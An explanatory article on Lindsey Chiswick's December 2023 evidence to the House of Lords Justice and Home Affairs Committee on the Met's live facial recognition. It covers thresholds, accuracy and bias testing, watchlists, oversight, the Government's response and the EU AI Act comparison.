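# Lindsey Chiswick's evidence to the Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee on live facial recognition

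## The technology, the witness and the inquiry

Live facial recognition (LFR) software compares the faces of people walking past a camera, in real time, with a list of people the police are looking for. On 12 December 2023 Lindsey Chiswick defended its use before the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee (the committee). She was then director of intelligence at the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), which polices London outside the City. The committee's transcript, *Live facial recognition* (2023), contains thirteen numbered questions, ranging from how the Met picks a location to who appoints its ethics panel.

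At that point only two forces in England and Wales, the Met and South Wales Police, had the equipment. South Wales had already taken its cameras to Northamptonshire and Essex, and Chiswick was advising other forces that wanted to start. No Act of Parliament set out when the police could scan a crowd or whom they could look for, so the committee was in effect asking whether the police could go on writing most of the rules themselves as more forces used the cameras. Chiswick argued that existing law and national guidance already governed the practice. Karen Yeung, a law professor on the same panel, wanted Parliament to legislate.

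### How LFR works

A deployment is one LFR operation at a chosen place for a limited time. For each one, the Met first builds a new watchlist, the set of images the police want to match. The software converts every image into a template, a string of numbers that describes the face. Officers then set up cameras, usually around a marked van, and put out signs.

In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, two High Court judges, Holgate and Farbey (2026), described what happens next under the Met's policy of September 2024. Neither side disputed their account. A passer-by enters the "zone of recognition", the area where the camera can get a usable picture of a face. The software makes a template from that face and compares it with the templates on the watchlist, which produces a similarity score. If the score exceeds the similarity threshold, a number the police have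 set in advance, the system sends an alert. An alert means only that two faces look alike. If there is no alert, the system immediately deletes the passer-by's template.

Chiswick described the comparison as one between sets of facial measurements in evidence to MPs in May 2023, published as the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2023). Tony Mansfield, a scientist at the National Physical Laboratory who had tested the Met's software, corrected this slightly at the same hearing. Machine learning, rather than a person, selects the features that best separate one face from another, so the numbers need not correspond to anything a person would recognise, such as the distance between the eyes. The score is therefore the only explanation an officer can get from the system. Paul Roberts of NEC, the company that supplies both forces, told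 the Justice and Home Affairs Committee: "Similarity is our measure of explainability."

When an alert comes in, an officer in the van sees the two faces side by side on a large screen, and officers on the pavement see the same pair and the score on a device like a smartphone. Roberts explained that when police search images after a crime, they have tools for measuring facial features in detail. On a live deployment, the person would have vanished into the crowd before anyone could use them, so the human check is a quick look at two photographs. Officers can ignore the alert if they see no likeness; if they do see one, they walk over, start a conversation and ask for identification. Yeung and Mark Travis of South Wales Police disagreed about much else, but both told the peers that an alert alone does not justify an arrest.

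Police and suppliers call this arrangement the "human in the loop". Baroness Hamwee, who chaired the committee, said that the phrase had become "a bit of a mantra". It is broad enough to cover both a trained examiner's careful comparison and a glance at a phone in a busy street, and the limited time available on a deployment makes the glance more likely.

Chiswick told the peers that the scan was "fleeting" and that the system immediately destroys the image of anyone who does not match. She was still using much the same words in Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (May 2026). The system does immediately delete the biometric template of anyone who does not match, and it blurs unmatched faces on the officers' screen. But under the 2024 policy the Met may keep the video footage for up to 31 days, though it deletes the watchlist within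 24 hours. Chiswick's statement to MPs that "we do not collect data" on a deployment was too strong, since the system has to take biometric data from everyone who walks through the zone in order to rule most of them out. The courts treat even that brief processing as an interference with private life, though a small one.

### What the threshold does

An example with invented numbers shows why the threshold matters. Suppose a wanted man scores 0.72 when he walks straight towards the camera and 0.61 when he is looking down at his phone, while a stranger who resembles him scores 0.64. With the threshold at 0.60, all three scores produce alerts, and officers may stop the stranger. At 0.66, the system no longer flags the stranger, but it also misses the wanted man when he looks down. No threshold would flag the wanted man looking down without also flagging the stranger, who scores higher. Changing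 the threshold doesn't change the scores, though a better camera or better software might separate them.

Mansfield told MPs that, in general, a stricter threshold lowers the rates of both false and true detections, and a looser one raises both. He added that at low thresholds the software began to show a bias against Black people, though he believed the Met had not been using thresholds in that range. Setting the threshold is therefore a policing decision as well as a technical one. It determines how many innocent people the police are prepared to bother for each wanted person they find and, at low thresholds, it also affects who those innocent people are.

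False alerts, where the system matches someone to the wrong watchlist image, are also easier to count than missed matches. The Met can usually count a false alert because an officer compares the faces or speaks to the person. If the system misses a wanted person, there is no record of it, and nobody knows how many wanted people were in the crowd. If a force raised its threshold, its published count of false alerts would fall, but its deployment records would not show the additional wanted people it missed. The Met has a partial check for misses. Chiswick told MPs that staff whose faces are on a separate test list walk past the cameras about every 40 minutes. The National Physical Laboratory got a proper estimate by recruiting volunteers and counting how often the system recognised them, which was about nine times in ten.

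The false-alert rate also depends on the length of the watchlist. The software compares each passer-by with every image on the list, so if 10,000 people pass the camera and the list has 10,000 images, it makes 100 million comparisons, each with a small chance of a coincidental likeness. A rate measured with a short list will therefore not hold for a long one at the same threshold.

LFR is easy to confuse with retrospective facial recognition, which is much more common. In a retrospective search, the police start with a picture they already have, such as a CCTV frame from a burglary, and search stored images for the person in it. Lord Sharpe of Epsom, a Home Office minister, told the Lords in November 2022 that every force did this and that South Wales Police made about 100 identifications a month that way (Hansard, *Technology Rules*, 2022). Chiswick described another version to MPs, in which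 an officer photographs a suspect with a phone and the software checks the picture immediately. In both cases the police have singled somebody out before they search, whereas with LFR they scan everyone who passes. Nearly all of those people are of no interest to the police, which is why LFR draws much more protest.

### Chiswick's posts

Chiswick held three jobs when she gave evidence to the Lords. She had been the Met's director of intelligence since September 2018. She was also the senior person responsible for the force's use of LFR. According to Holgate and Farbey, she took over that responsibility from a deputy assistant commissioner in November 2019. The Met moved from trials to full operational use two months later, so she has been responsible for LFR in London throughout its operational use. Her third job was national lead on facial recognition for the National Police Chiefs' Council,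 the body through which chief officers coordinate policy. In that role she ran a strategic board with South Wales Police, along with working groups that met every two months and advised interested forces on buying the technology, testing it and assessing its impact.

Chiswick's evidence is unusually well informed but also far from disinterested. Peers asked her whether the Met's safeguards were good enough, and she was in charge of them. She was also one of the people advising other forces, and peers asked her whether their advice would be consistent.

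Chiswick had already given evidence to MPs on 24 May 2023, for a Commons inquiry into the governance of AI. That session took place less than three weeks after the Met had used LFR at the King's coronation, and it covered many of the same questions as the Lords session: who goes on a watchlist, what happens to the data, whether the software is biased and who oversees its use.

Chiswick changed jobs in November 2024, becoming the Met's Director of Performance and Insight, but continued to work on LFR. She gave evidence for the force in the High Court case, and in May 2026 Reuters still described her as both the national and the Met lead for LFR.

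### The committee and its 2022 report

A select committee of the House of Lords can call witnesses, question them in public, publish recommendations and write to ministers. It cannot change the law or give orders to a police force, and ministers may reject its recommendations. The Government replies to a committee's report, and the House then debates it, usually on a motion that "takes note" of the report without committing anyone to anything. A committee's influence comes from publicity and from getting ministers and officials to explain themselves on the record.

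The Justice and Home Affairs Committee had already examined police technology in its first report, *Technology rules?* (2022), published on 30 March that year. The report covered AI and similar tools across the justice system in England and Wales, but mostly in policing because, as Hamwee later told the House, "that was where the evidence led us". Members had known little about the subject when they started. After some tuition, she said in the same speech in Hansard, "we confessed ourselves terrified".

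The report found that police forces were adopting these tools faster than anyone was scrutinising them, and largely out of public view. It warned of harm to human rights and to the fairness of trials. Its main proposal was an Act of Parliament setting out general principles, supported by detailed regulations. It also recommended statutory ethics committees and a single national body to set minimum scientific standards and certify products against them. techUK's *Report on advent of new technology in the justice system*, a summary by the technology industry's trade association, highlights two further proposals, a compulsory register of the algorithms in use and a duty of candour on the police about their use of AI.

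The Government replied on 23 June 2022 and rejected most of it. Computer Weekly reported that Kit Malthouse, then policing minister, had already told the committee in January that the courts should test police technology and that new legislation would "stifle innovation". Hamwee wrote to the Home Secretary, Priti Patel, about the reply in July, and Lord Sharpe explained the Government's reasons more fully in the November debate. He argued that compulsory transparency rules could become a tick-box exercise and that a statutory ethics committee might override locally elected officials. He also argued that certification could give false confidence in a product, and that forces might rely on the certificate instead of justifying their own decisions.

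Lord Sharpe's worry about certificates is serious, because a certificate can show that software matches faces well without showing that scanning a particular street on a particular day is justified. Yet in the same speech in Hansard he reassured peers about bias by citing the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's tests of the two forces' algorithm. By relying on an outside laboratory's results, the minister conceded much of the case for independent standards. His objections to certificates and ethics panels also barely addressed the central proposal, which was for legislation. He answered that proposal by saying that the existing framework of common law (law made by court decisions), human rights, data protection and equality law was already adequate, and that the Government would "act when the need is clear".

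LFR had been an important part of the 2022 inquiry, and by late 2023 the committee wanted to know what had changed. It had very little time because its membership was about to turn over. Hamwee closed the session by calling it "a very short inquiry, too short for the subject", but said it was the best the committee could manage before the membership changed. In its notice of the meeting, *Live Facial Recognition* (2023), the Justice and Home Affairs Committee said it would ask how people work with the software, how forces buy it, who holds them to account and how open they are about using it.

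Three of the four witnesses had a stake in the technology. Chiswick gave evidence alongside Travis, a temporary deputy chief constable responsible for facial recognition at South Wales Police, and Roberts, head of strategy at NEC Software Solutions. Roberts had also been a witness in *Bridges*, the earlier court case over South Wales's use of LFR. Yeung, who works on law, ethics and informatics at the University of Birmingham, was the only outside critic. She began by saying she did not doubt the two forces' good intentions. The committee heard no minister, regulator or campaign group, and nobody the police had stopped by mistake.

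The morning was still uncomfortable for the police, mainly because several peers did the cross-examining themselves. Baroness Chakrabarti pressed Chiswick on the source of her legal powers and Travis on watchlists that included people not wanted for any crime. Yeung appeared by video link with poor sound, and the transcript marks her as "[Inaudible]" just as she reaches what she thinks the country needs. A footnote gives the missing words as "a specific legislative regime" with clear and effective safeguards.

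## Chiswick's case for police use

Chiswick began by telling the House of Lords Justice and Home Affairs Committee how the Met had used LFR in Croydon, south London, on the evening of 7 December 2023, five days before the hearing. Her account covered the operation from the decision to go there to the arrests, and it contains most of her argument.

### The Croydon deployment

The Met went to Croydon because of violence there. Chiswick said the area had the year's highest murder rate and the most knife crime, and that its growing nightlife had brought problems such as violence against women and girls. The police call this reasoning the "intelligence case". Officers were already in Croydon for a wider operation before Christmas.

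Staff then based the watchlist on the types of crime in the intelligence case. They looked for people wanted for violence, violent robbery and other serious offences, and for people wanted on warrant. An officer of at least superintendent rank had to approve the list. The Met chose that rank to match the one required to approve directed surveillance, in which police covertly watch someone as part of an investigation.

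The cameras stood near East and West Croydon stations, according to Counter Terror Business' *Live Facial Recognition leads to arrests in Croydon*, and officers arrested seven men. One was a suspect in a rape and a burglary, and another was on recall to prison for robbery. Chiswick's list also included suspected fraud, drug offences and criminal damage, and a failure to appear in court over a road traffic offence. She called these "seven significant offences", which overstates the traffic case. She also said the police could not have found the men without LFR, but gave no evidence that other methods, such as visiting their homes, would have failed.

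Her best argument was that an officer cannot remember all of the 100 wanted faces they may see at a morning briefing, whereas the software can. She said everything after the alert is normal policing. On this view, LFR gives the police no new power over anyone. They have always looked for wanted people in crowds, and the software makes them much better at it, though it also briefly scans everyone else's face. Opponents of LFR have to explain why the rape suspect in Croydon should have been able to walk past the police unrecognised.

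Baroness Hamwee asked whether the scale of the search made a difference, since a deployment is far bigger than a couple of officers crossing Oxford Circus. Chiswick replied that London has a lot of wanted people and that the balance between security and privacy seemed fair to her. She gave a reason for searching on a large scale, but did not say whether scanning tens of thousands of people is still the same kind of act as an officer looking around.

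### Who goes on a watchlist

Nobody at the Met had considered each person on the Croydon list separately. Travis said South Wales Police selected whole categories of people from its records, and Chiswick confirmed that the Met did the same. Yeung thought this was wrong in principle. The Met had used a list of 9,700 images at Oxford Circus in 2022, and she wanted to know how it had decided that including each one was lawful, necessary and proportionate. She argued that in a liberal democracy the state has to justify every decision to use its coercive power against an individual.

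Yeung also pointed out that the Met had publicly said its lists contained only people wanted for serious crimes, yet it had arrested shoplifters. Chiswick answered that seriousness depends on the place. She said an Oxford Street list might include prolific shoplifters as well as murderers and rapists, because repeated theft and threats to staff are serious to a shopkeeper. That is true, but if the police and local businesses can decide together what counts as serious, the word hardly limits who goes on the list.

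Yeung's objection is weakest where a court has issued a warrant, because someone has already made a decision about that individual. Many of the people the Met finds are in this position. It made 962 arrests in the year to September 2025, including 549 of people wanted by the courts, according to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*.

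The objection has more force for people who are not wanted for arrest. Baroness Chakrabarti raised the list that Northamptonshire Police used at the Silverstone Grand Prix with equipment from South Wales. Only 234 of the 790 people on it were wanted for arrest. Chiswick acknowledged that Metropolitan Police lists could also include people who were not wanted criminals, and mentioned victims and witnesses. When someone later asked under freedom of information how many people on one list were not wanted for arrest, the Metropolitan Police replied that it had deleted the list and no longer held the information. Deleting a list promptly protects the people on it, but also removes the evidence an outsider would need to check how the police chose them.

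Many of the images are custody photographs, and the police may have no right to keep some of them, an issue nobody raised at the hearing. Computer Weekly's *Police defend facial recognition target selection to Lords* cites a 2012 High Court ruling that it was unlawful to treat photographs of unconvicted people the same way as those of convicted people. Ten years later, the police lead on records management put the number of images that may be held unlawfully at 19 million.

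Chiswick also said that the make-up of a watchlist might change with the location. The Met's recent watchlists look much less tailored. The Metropolitan Police's *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026) shows that nearly all of them have between 16,800 and 18,800 images, whatever the location. On 4 September 2026 the Met used a list of 18,519 images at Clapham Junction and another of the same size on Walworth Road. Two days later it used a list of 18,500 images at a football match. Lists of equal size could still contain different people, but it would be odd for a list tailored to one shopping street to be almost the same size as one tailored to a football crowd. Most of the names are probably used across London, with fairly few added for each location.

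### The scan and the stop

Chiswick defended the scan as fleeting, which Yeung compared to telling someone you had seen them naked only very briefly. Yeung was concerned that a technology that can check everyone who passes may change how people feel and behave in public, even if each check is short. She said the Met had scanned 144,000 faces in 2022 and made eight arrests, none for a serious crime.

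She overstated that last point. Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus* reported that the people arrested on 7 July 2022 included a man wanted for assaulting an emergency worker and two people wanted for possessing Class A drugs with intent to supply. But her argument about scale doesn't depend on it, because the other 143,992 scans took place regardless of what the eight people had done.

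Yeung also objected to what happens after an alert. In her view, an alert alone does not amount to reasonable suspicion, meaning objective grounds for thinking a particular person has committed an offence, so anyone who shows an officer identification at that point does so voluntarily. She added that being singled out by the police in public is stigmatising, and that as a non-white woman she was very conscious of how unequally this affects people.

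Chiswick accepted that officers sometimes stop the wrong person. She said they discover the mistake through "a fingerprint or another check" and let the person go, and that they are trained to handle the conversation with empathy. In February 2024, two months after the hearing, officers near London Bridge station stopped Shaun Thompson because the system had mistaken him for his brother. They threatened him with arrest when he declined to give his fingerprints. Thompson described the stop as "intimidating" and "aggressive" in the BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*, and later took the Met to court.

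This stop shows how the human check can fail, though one case cannot show how officers usually behave. Chiswick had presented the officer as the safeguard against the software's mistakes, but these officers treated a false alert as a reason to press an innocent man for proof. If an alert isn't enough to justify an arrest, declining to help the police confirm it shouldn't be enough either.

The Met's figures also suggest that the officer's glance at the two photographs misses many errors. The BBC reported that the system wrongly flagged ten people in the year to September 2025. Officers did not stop four of them, and spoke to the other six for less than five minutes each. None of the ten was arrested, which supports Chiswick's account of what normally happens. But in most cases the police discovered the mistake only after approaching the person.

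### How accurate the system is

Chiswick told the peers that the Met had made 26 arrests in 19 deployments, with two false alerts. She called the system "extraordinarily accurate", but said this applied only to the algorithm the Met was using. Travis reported no errors among 819,943 people scanned in South Wales over the previous year.

Both forces relied on a test they had commissioned from the National Physical Laboratory. For *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, Mansfield (2023) sent 405 volunteers past the cameras at five real deployments in July and August 2022, four in central London and one in Cardiff. Most volunteers came from film extras agencies, and some were police cadets. They walked past the cameras about 4,000 times, among crowds totalling roughly 132,000 people. Mansfield later replayed the video against two sets of images. He used one set,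 which contained pictures of the volunteers, to measure how often the system recognised them. He used the other, which contained about 178,000 custody pictures of other people, in equal numbers of men and women from Asian, Black and White groups, to measure how often the system wrongly matched a volunteer to a stranger.

At a similarity threshold of 0.60, the software's default, the system recognised volunteers 89% of the time. It made 12 false matches in 4,000 passes, a rate of 0.3%. The test list had about 178,000 entries, so Mansfield divided the rate by 17.8 to estimate the rate for a list of 10,000. The result was 0.017%, or about one false alert for every 6,000 people. This well-known figure is therefore an estimate based on 12 errors involving only seven volunteers.

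Mansfield's results at different thresholds show the trade-off. The figures below come from runs with the original face-detection settings. At a threshold of 0.60, the system recognised slightly fewer people with these settings than with the adjusted ones, which produced the 89% figure.

| Threshold | Volunteers recognised | Expected false alerts, list of 10,000 | Volunteers wrongly matched (Asian / Black / White) |
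|---|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | 79% | Fewer than 1 in 25,000 | 0 / 0 / 0 |
| 0.62 | 82% | About 1 in 25,000 | 0 / 1 / 0 |
| 0.60 | 85% | About 1 in 7,000 | 2 / 4 / 0 |
| 0.58 | 88% | About 1 in 3,700 | 4 / 11 / 0 |
| 0.56 | 94% | About 1 in 1,500 | 8 / 22 / 3 |

At a threshold of 0.56, two thirds of the volunteers the system wrongly matched were Black, although Black volunteers made only 29% of the passes. Mansfield found that this difference was statistically significant, but he found no significant difference at 0.60 or above. The system recognised men 90% of the time and women 87% of the time, which was not a significant difference. It recognised Black women least often, 83% of the time against 90% for everyone else, a gap that narrowly missed the usual cut-off for significance.

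On this basis Chiswick told the peers that the Met knew how to operate the system "in a non-biased way". That claim is stronger than the test supports. Mansfield counted the system as fair if he found no significant difference between groups, but with only seven people wrongly matched at 0.60, all of them Asian or Black, the test could easily have missed a real difference. At 0.64 there were no false matches in any group, which is a better reason for confidence, but the system also missed about one volunteer in five. It would probably do worse with a real crowd, because Mansfield had asked the volunteers not to look down at their phones.

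The test also helps explain why Thompson's case involved a brother. A pair of identical twins among the volunteers scored between 0.7 and 0.8 against each other's photographs, well above any threshold in the test. The system still identified each twin correctly because both were on the list and each matched their own picture better. If only one had been on it, the other would probably have set off an alert. A pair of fraternal twins scored no higher than strangers, so family resemblance is not always a problem. But an average error rate is a poor guide to the risk for someone who closely resembles a wanted relative.

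### Errors per face and errors per alert

At one false alert per 6,000 faces, the 144,000 faces scanned in 2022 would produce 24 false alerts, three times the number of arrests Yeung counted. If the system had also sent 16 correct alerts, 24 of 40 alerts, or 60%, would have been wrong, even though 99.98% of passers-by triggered no false alert. Baroness Henig was alarmed to have read that more than half the people flagged in a London shopping centre had been misidentified. A figure like that is compatible with a very low error rate per face.

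The error rate per face measures the risk to an ordinary passer-by, while the error rate per alert measures how far an officer can trust an alert on their phone and depends heavily on how many people from the watchlist walk past. In a British Transport Police trial at London stations, the force had scanned more than 330,000 faces by June 2026 and received one alert, which was false, according to the campaign group Big Brother Watch in *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026). The trial's error rate per face was about the same as the Met's in 2024–25, but its error rate per alert was 100%. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) put the final total at more than 500,000 faces and the cost at £320,000, with no arrests directly from LFR.

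Chiswick's figures imply a much lower false alert rate for the Met than Mansfield's estimate of one per 6,000 faces. Byline Times (2023) obtained figures for the Met's first 13 deployments of 2023, which scanned about 247,764 faces and led to 12 arrests. Mansfield's rate would have produced about 41 false alerts in those deployments, whereas Chiswick reported two over a longer period.

The BBC reported that the Met scanned more than three million faces in the year to September 2025 and had ten false alerts, a rate of 0.0003%. *LFR helping to make the capital safer, according to new report* (Jacques, 2025) gives a total of 2,077 alerts, so about one alert in 200 was wrong. The Met also made one arrest for roughly every 3,100 faces scanned, compared with one for every 18,000 in 2022, and longer watchlists are probably part of the reason. Yeung had questioned whether accurate software would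 produce useful results on the street, but in London, at least, it now produces many more arrests.

The Met's 2026 record covers about 295 deployments up to 16 October, all with the threshold at 0.64. Its entries add up to roughly 2,880 alerts and nearly 1,500 arrests, with 17 confirmed false alerts, or one in 170. Officers never confirmed another 50 or so alerts, and the Met classes them all as true. If they were all false, the error rate would rise to about one in 40.

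A correct alert does not always lead to an arrest. At Tooting Broadway on 26 March 2026, the Met recorded 15 true alerts and two arrests, and took no action in 12 cases. Some people are on a watchlist so that officers can check whether they are obeying court conditions. The Met counts such a stop as a success for the software in its accuracy figures even if the person has done nothing wrong that day, which is reasonable for a measure of face matching.

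Chiswick's later language blurs these distinctions. In 2023 she readily accepted that some of the people on the lists were shoplifters. In Biometric Update's *London police says facial recognition contributed to murder rate drop*, she described more than 1,700 people arrested since the start of 2024 as "dangerous offenders". Yet when the total was just over 1,400, the BBC reported that just over 1,000 of those arrested had been charged or cautioned.

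Eight of the ten people wrongly flagged in 2024–25 were Black. The Met replied that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Whether that is right depends on the racial mix of the people scanned. If everyone had the same chance of a false alert and half the people scanned were Black, eight or more of the ten would be Black about 5% of the time. If 40% were Black, it would happen about 1% of the time. Black people make up much less than half of London's population, so the Met's reply holds only if the people it scanned were very different from the city as a whole, or if it was comparing the ten with some other group. Where the Met sends its vans may account for some of the gap. In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, a Green member, found that more than half of the 2024 deployments were in areas with above-average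 Black populations. That would make the software look less biased, but it would still wrongly flag Black Londoners more often.

### Public support

Chiswick told the peers that in surveys over the previous three years, between 60% and 80% of the public had supported police use of LFR. Baroness Sanderson, who lives in Brixton, doubted that a general survey was a good guide to opinion in an area already harmed by stop and search. Chiswick agreed that support was lower in some communities, citing a survey by the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, which oversees the Met. She thought better explanation would help, because people often arrived at local meetings hostile and left supportive. The Met had not yet used LFR in Brixton. It did so three times between February and July 2026, with 25 alerts each time.

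Later polls put support at or above the top of her range. In 2025 the BBC reported that 85% of respondents to a survey by the Mayor's Office backed using LFR to find serious and violent criminals, people wanted by the courts and people at risk. The Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of live facial recognition* put support among Londoners at 80% in 2026. The small difference could easily come from the wording of the questions, and there is no sign that support collapsed as deployments increased.

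The 2025 question described the purposes people are most likely to approve of. Someone who wants the police to find a rapist may feel differently about a watchlist that includes shoplifters, witnesses or people complying with court orders. The overall figure also gives no more weight to people who live near the cameras than to those who rarely pass one, so the Met cannot use it to determine whether people in Brixton agree.

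## The committee's case on standards, oversight and expansion

*Letter dated 26 January 2024 from Baroness Hamwee* (2024) set out the committee's conclusions to James Cleverly, the Home Secretary, just over six weeks after the hearing. Parliament published it the next day. The committee accepted that LFR might be a valuable tool for catching criminals and did not ask the police to stop using it. But members worried that forces were expanding its use without proper scrutiny.

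The committee mainly asked for legislation. According to Biometric Update's *Live facial recognition law and regulatory framework needed*, it also wanted a clear definition of serious crime, specific criteria for watchlists, a national training programme, better public notice, compulsory registration of the algorithms and independent scrutiny. It asked the Government to lead a public debate and write rules that would still work as the technology changed.

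Ministers were more interested in getting the police to use the technology. In late 2023 Chris Philp, then policing minister, told police chiefs in *Letter to police on AI enabled facial recognition searches* that he was "very supportive" of LFR in places that attract large crowds. The Government answered the committee on 25 March 2024 in *Government's response to the Committee's letter of 26 January 2024*. On each recommendation, it either defended the existing arrangements or said it was already doing what the committee wanted, as Computer Weekly's *Government dismisses Lords' concerns over facial recognition* reported. That month's Budget included £230 million for police technology, some of it for LFR.

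### Serious crime and the Silverstone watchlist

Travis had told the committee that South Wales Police used LFR against "the most serious crime and the most serious vulnerability". Members noticed that watchlists also contained shoplifters. They asked the Home Secretary how forces defined serious crime, whether they all used the same definition, and how it affected their judgments of necessity and proportionality.

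The watchlist for the 2023 Silverstone Grand Prix named 790 people, 556 of whom were not wanted for arrest. Baroness Chakrabarti said Northamptonshire's chief constable had been looking for protesters. Travis, who had approved the loan of the equipment, replied that Northamptonshire believed some people would try to enter a place where they would endanger their own or others' lives. South Wales had supplied the cameras and operators, but Northamptonshire had chosen the names, and Travis said Northamptonshire had to account for them.

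The police can have good reason to look for someone who has not yet committed a crime, such as a person who plans to run in front of racing cars, but it is hard to see why that would require a list of 556 people. Travis said that if South Wales ever used LFR in such a case, it would list only people it believed had that intention. The same cameras and trained staff could therefore search for very different groups of people, depending on which force had borrowed them. Chakrabarti called this a "patchwork of totally differential criteria". Even the two established forces differed on who could authorise a deployment. In South Wales it had to be an assistant chief constable or above, while in London it could be a superintendent.

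The committee wanted compulsory criteria for watchlists, set in statute. It also wanted national rules, or at least guidelines, on how forces should assess crowd scanning before and after a deployment. According to Computer Weekly's *Lords question legality of police facial recognition*, the committee also asked whether someone independent should approve each watchlist.

The Government replied that the police were best placed to decide who went on a watchlist. In *Minister Philp to Jess Phillips MP Criminal Justice Bill*, Philp pointed out that the College of Policing's guidance already set out the permitted categories. The Government also said forces could look for less serious offenders while looking for serious ones. It cited the lower court in *Bridges*, which had seen a potential public benefit in listing everyone wanted on a warrant.

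This argument has some merit, because once the police are scanning a crowd for a rapist, adding a man who skipped a court date to the watchlist intrudes very little further on everyone else. But the same reasoning would justify adding almost anybody, so the seriousness of the crime would no longer limit whom the police can look for. The Government did not offer another limit that would be the same in every force.

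### Who trains the officers

Lord Blunkett, a former Home Secretary, asked how many people the forces had trained and what the training covered. Chiswick said seven Met officers had extensive training in matching faces and went out with the van on every deployment. Other officers got a briefing beforehand on the watchlist, the software, the handling of data and their own unconscious bias. South Wales Police had 20 trained operators.

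Blunkett then asked who had trained the trainers. Chiswick checked with Roberts that it was NEC, and Roberts confirmed it. NEC taught a small number of people in each force to use the product, who then added local policy and taught their colleagues.

It makes sense for a supplier to teach police how to use its software, but Yeung was more concerned about the law. She wanted to know how the police trained staff to decide who could go on a watchlist, and whether an officer who received an alert knew why the person was listed. An officer would need to approach a missing teenager very differently from a man wanted for rape. Roberts had said the officer's device could show which watchlist a face came from. That would answer part of Yeung's question if the force kept different categories of people on separate watchlists.

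Hamwee recalled visiting an Air Force base where a lawyer was available during every armed drone operation, and asked if the police had an equivalent. Chiswick mentioned a standard course on data protection and said the Met took legal advice when planning deployments.

When Blunkett asked whether the country needed a national programme, Chiswick called it "a really good idea" and an ambition, but said "we are not quite there yet" because only two forces had the equipment. She also said the College's guidance already provided a national standard. Travis added that South Wales sent its own trained staff with the cameras it lent.

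In 2023 that was a reasonable answer to the worry about consistency, at least for the people operating the system, but it would no longer work once other forces bought their own. The committee found no consistency in training and asked for the national programme. Essex Police, which had borrowed the South Wales equipment in 2023, later halted its own deployments until it could reduce the risks of bias and inaccuracy, according to Computer Weekly's *Met pushes ahead with major facial-recognition expansion* (2026). Chiswick had told the peers that her claims about accuracy applied to one algorithm, so other forces could not assume that their own systems would perform like the Met's. Essex's decision supports her warning.

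### An unused transparency register

The Government had created the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard so that public bodies could publish which algorithms they used, and why, in a common format. Lord Filkin asked whether the two forces had completed it. Travis said South Wales met and exceeded the standard's six criteria. Filkin asked twice more before Travis confirmed that the force had not registered.

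The Met had not registered either. Chiswick said she was "very happy to go away and register", and promised to raise the matter that Thursday with the national board she ran. Hamwee pointed out that ministers had stressed registration when the committee asked them why they were not regulating AI. Ministers had offered a voluntary register as an alternative to regulation, and the only two forces with LFR equipment had not used it.

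The committee recommended making registration compulsory, and the two forces' delay is a good argument for doing so. Both said they were committed to openness, and filling in the form was a small task, but neither had done it until a committee asked. Registration alone would not have told the public much more, since both forces already published their policies and the results of each deployment, and Filkin did not claim that a register was "the be-all and end-all". The Government said the Home Office would discuss the best approach with other departments. It had just made registration compulsory for central government, in February 2024, but not for the police.

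The committee was also dissatisfied with how forces told people about deployments. Rowe, in *Peer queries live facial technology*, quoted the committee's demand for a "national, clear and enforceable procedure". Chiswick had conceded that the Met's website was "probably a bit difficult to read". Travis had relied on the equipment being hard to miss, since it arrived in a big white van with signs on it.

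### "A body with teeth"

Baroness Sanderson suggested panels of local people to review LFR, like those for stop and search. Chiswick did not rule them out. She said she wanted "to be overseen by a body with teeth" so that she could demonstrate how she was operating. She also hoped oversight could become simpler. The Met had taken advice from the Mayor's Office for Policing and Crime, the London Policing Ethics Panel, the Information Commissioner and the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, among others.

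Few of these bodies had the enforcement powers she wanted. The Information Commissioner could enforce data protection law, but the ethics panel, whose members were appointed by the Mayor's Office, could only advise. When Lord Sandhurst asked if the Met had to follow the panel's recommendations, Chiswick said it did not, but that she could not imagine refusing "five very good and sensible recommendations". Sandhurst replied, "Well, it has not happened yet." Yeung said a survey of the 43 forces had found that most had an ethics committee, but that the committees had no common structure and forces had no duty to consult them.

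Chiswick knew of no formal complaint about the Met's use of LFR, and Travis said South Wales had not had one. He admitted that some people did not trust the complaints system, so the lack of complaints should not be taken as evidence that nobody objected.

Outsiders would also find it hard to examine the software. Yeung proposed an independent agency that could inspect it without publishing commercial secrets. Roberts compared NEC's training data to KFC's secret recipe, but agreed to discuss Yeung's proposal with his company. He argued that the results mattered more than the data used to build the system. For bias he was largely right, since Mansfield had measured errors by race without seeing the training images. But such a test covers only the version tested, and the Met was already on its third update from NEC. Regular testing by someone other than the police or the supplier would deal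 with much of the problem, and the committee asked for safeguards to allow independent scrutiny without exposing trade secrets.

The police witnesses' views on oversight were closer to the committee's than to the Government's. Travis said a central body with expert knowledge would help forces make decisions. But Philp (2024) assured the campaign group Privacy International on 20 March that LFR "has appropriate safeguards". At the time, the Government was trying to abolish the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner and put a new board in its place through its data protection bill. The Record's *British lawmakers question legality of live facial recognition technology* noted that the bill did not specify that the board would be independent of government. The bill fell at the 2024 election, and ministers did not commit to legislating for a dedicated regulator until the King's Speech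 in May 2026.

### The comparison with Europe

Yeung told the peers that the UK was "an outlier as a democratic state" in how fast it was adopting these technologies. Hamwee repeated the phrase when she published the letter. EU negotiators had agreed the outline of their AI Act four days before the hearing, and the committee asked why the British approach was so different.

Since February 2025, the final Act has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, with three exceptions. They may use it to search for missing people and for particular victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack. They may also look for suspects in listed crimes, such as murder, rape and armed robbery, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. A member state has to pass its own law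 before its police can use any of the exceptions, and a court or an independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency the police can start without approval, but they must request it within 24 hours.

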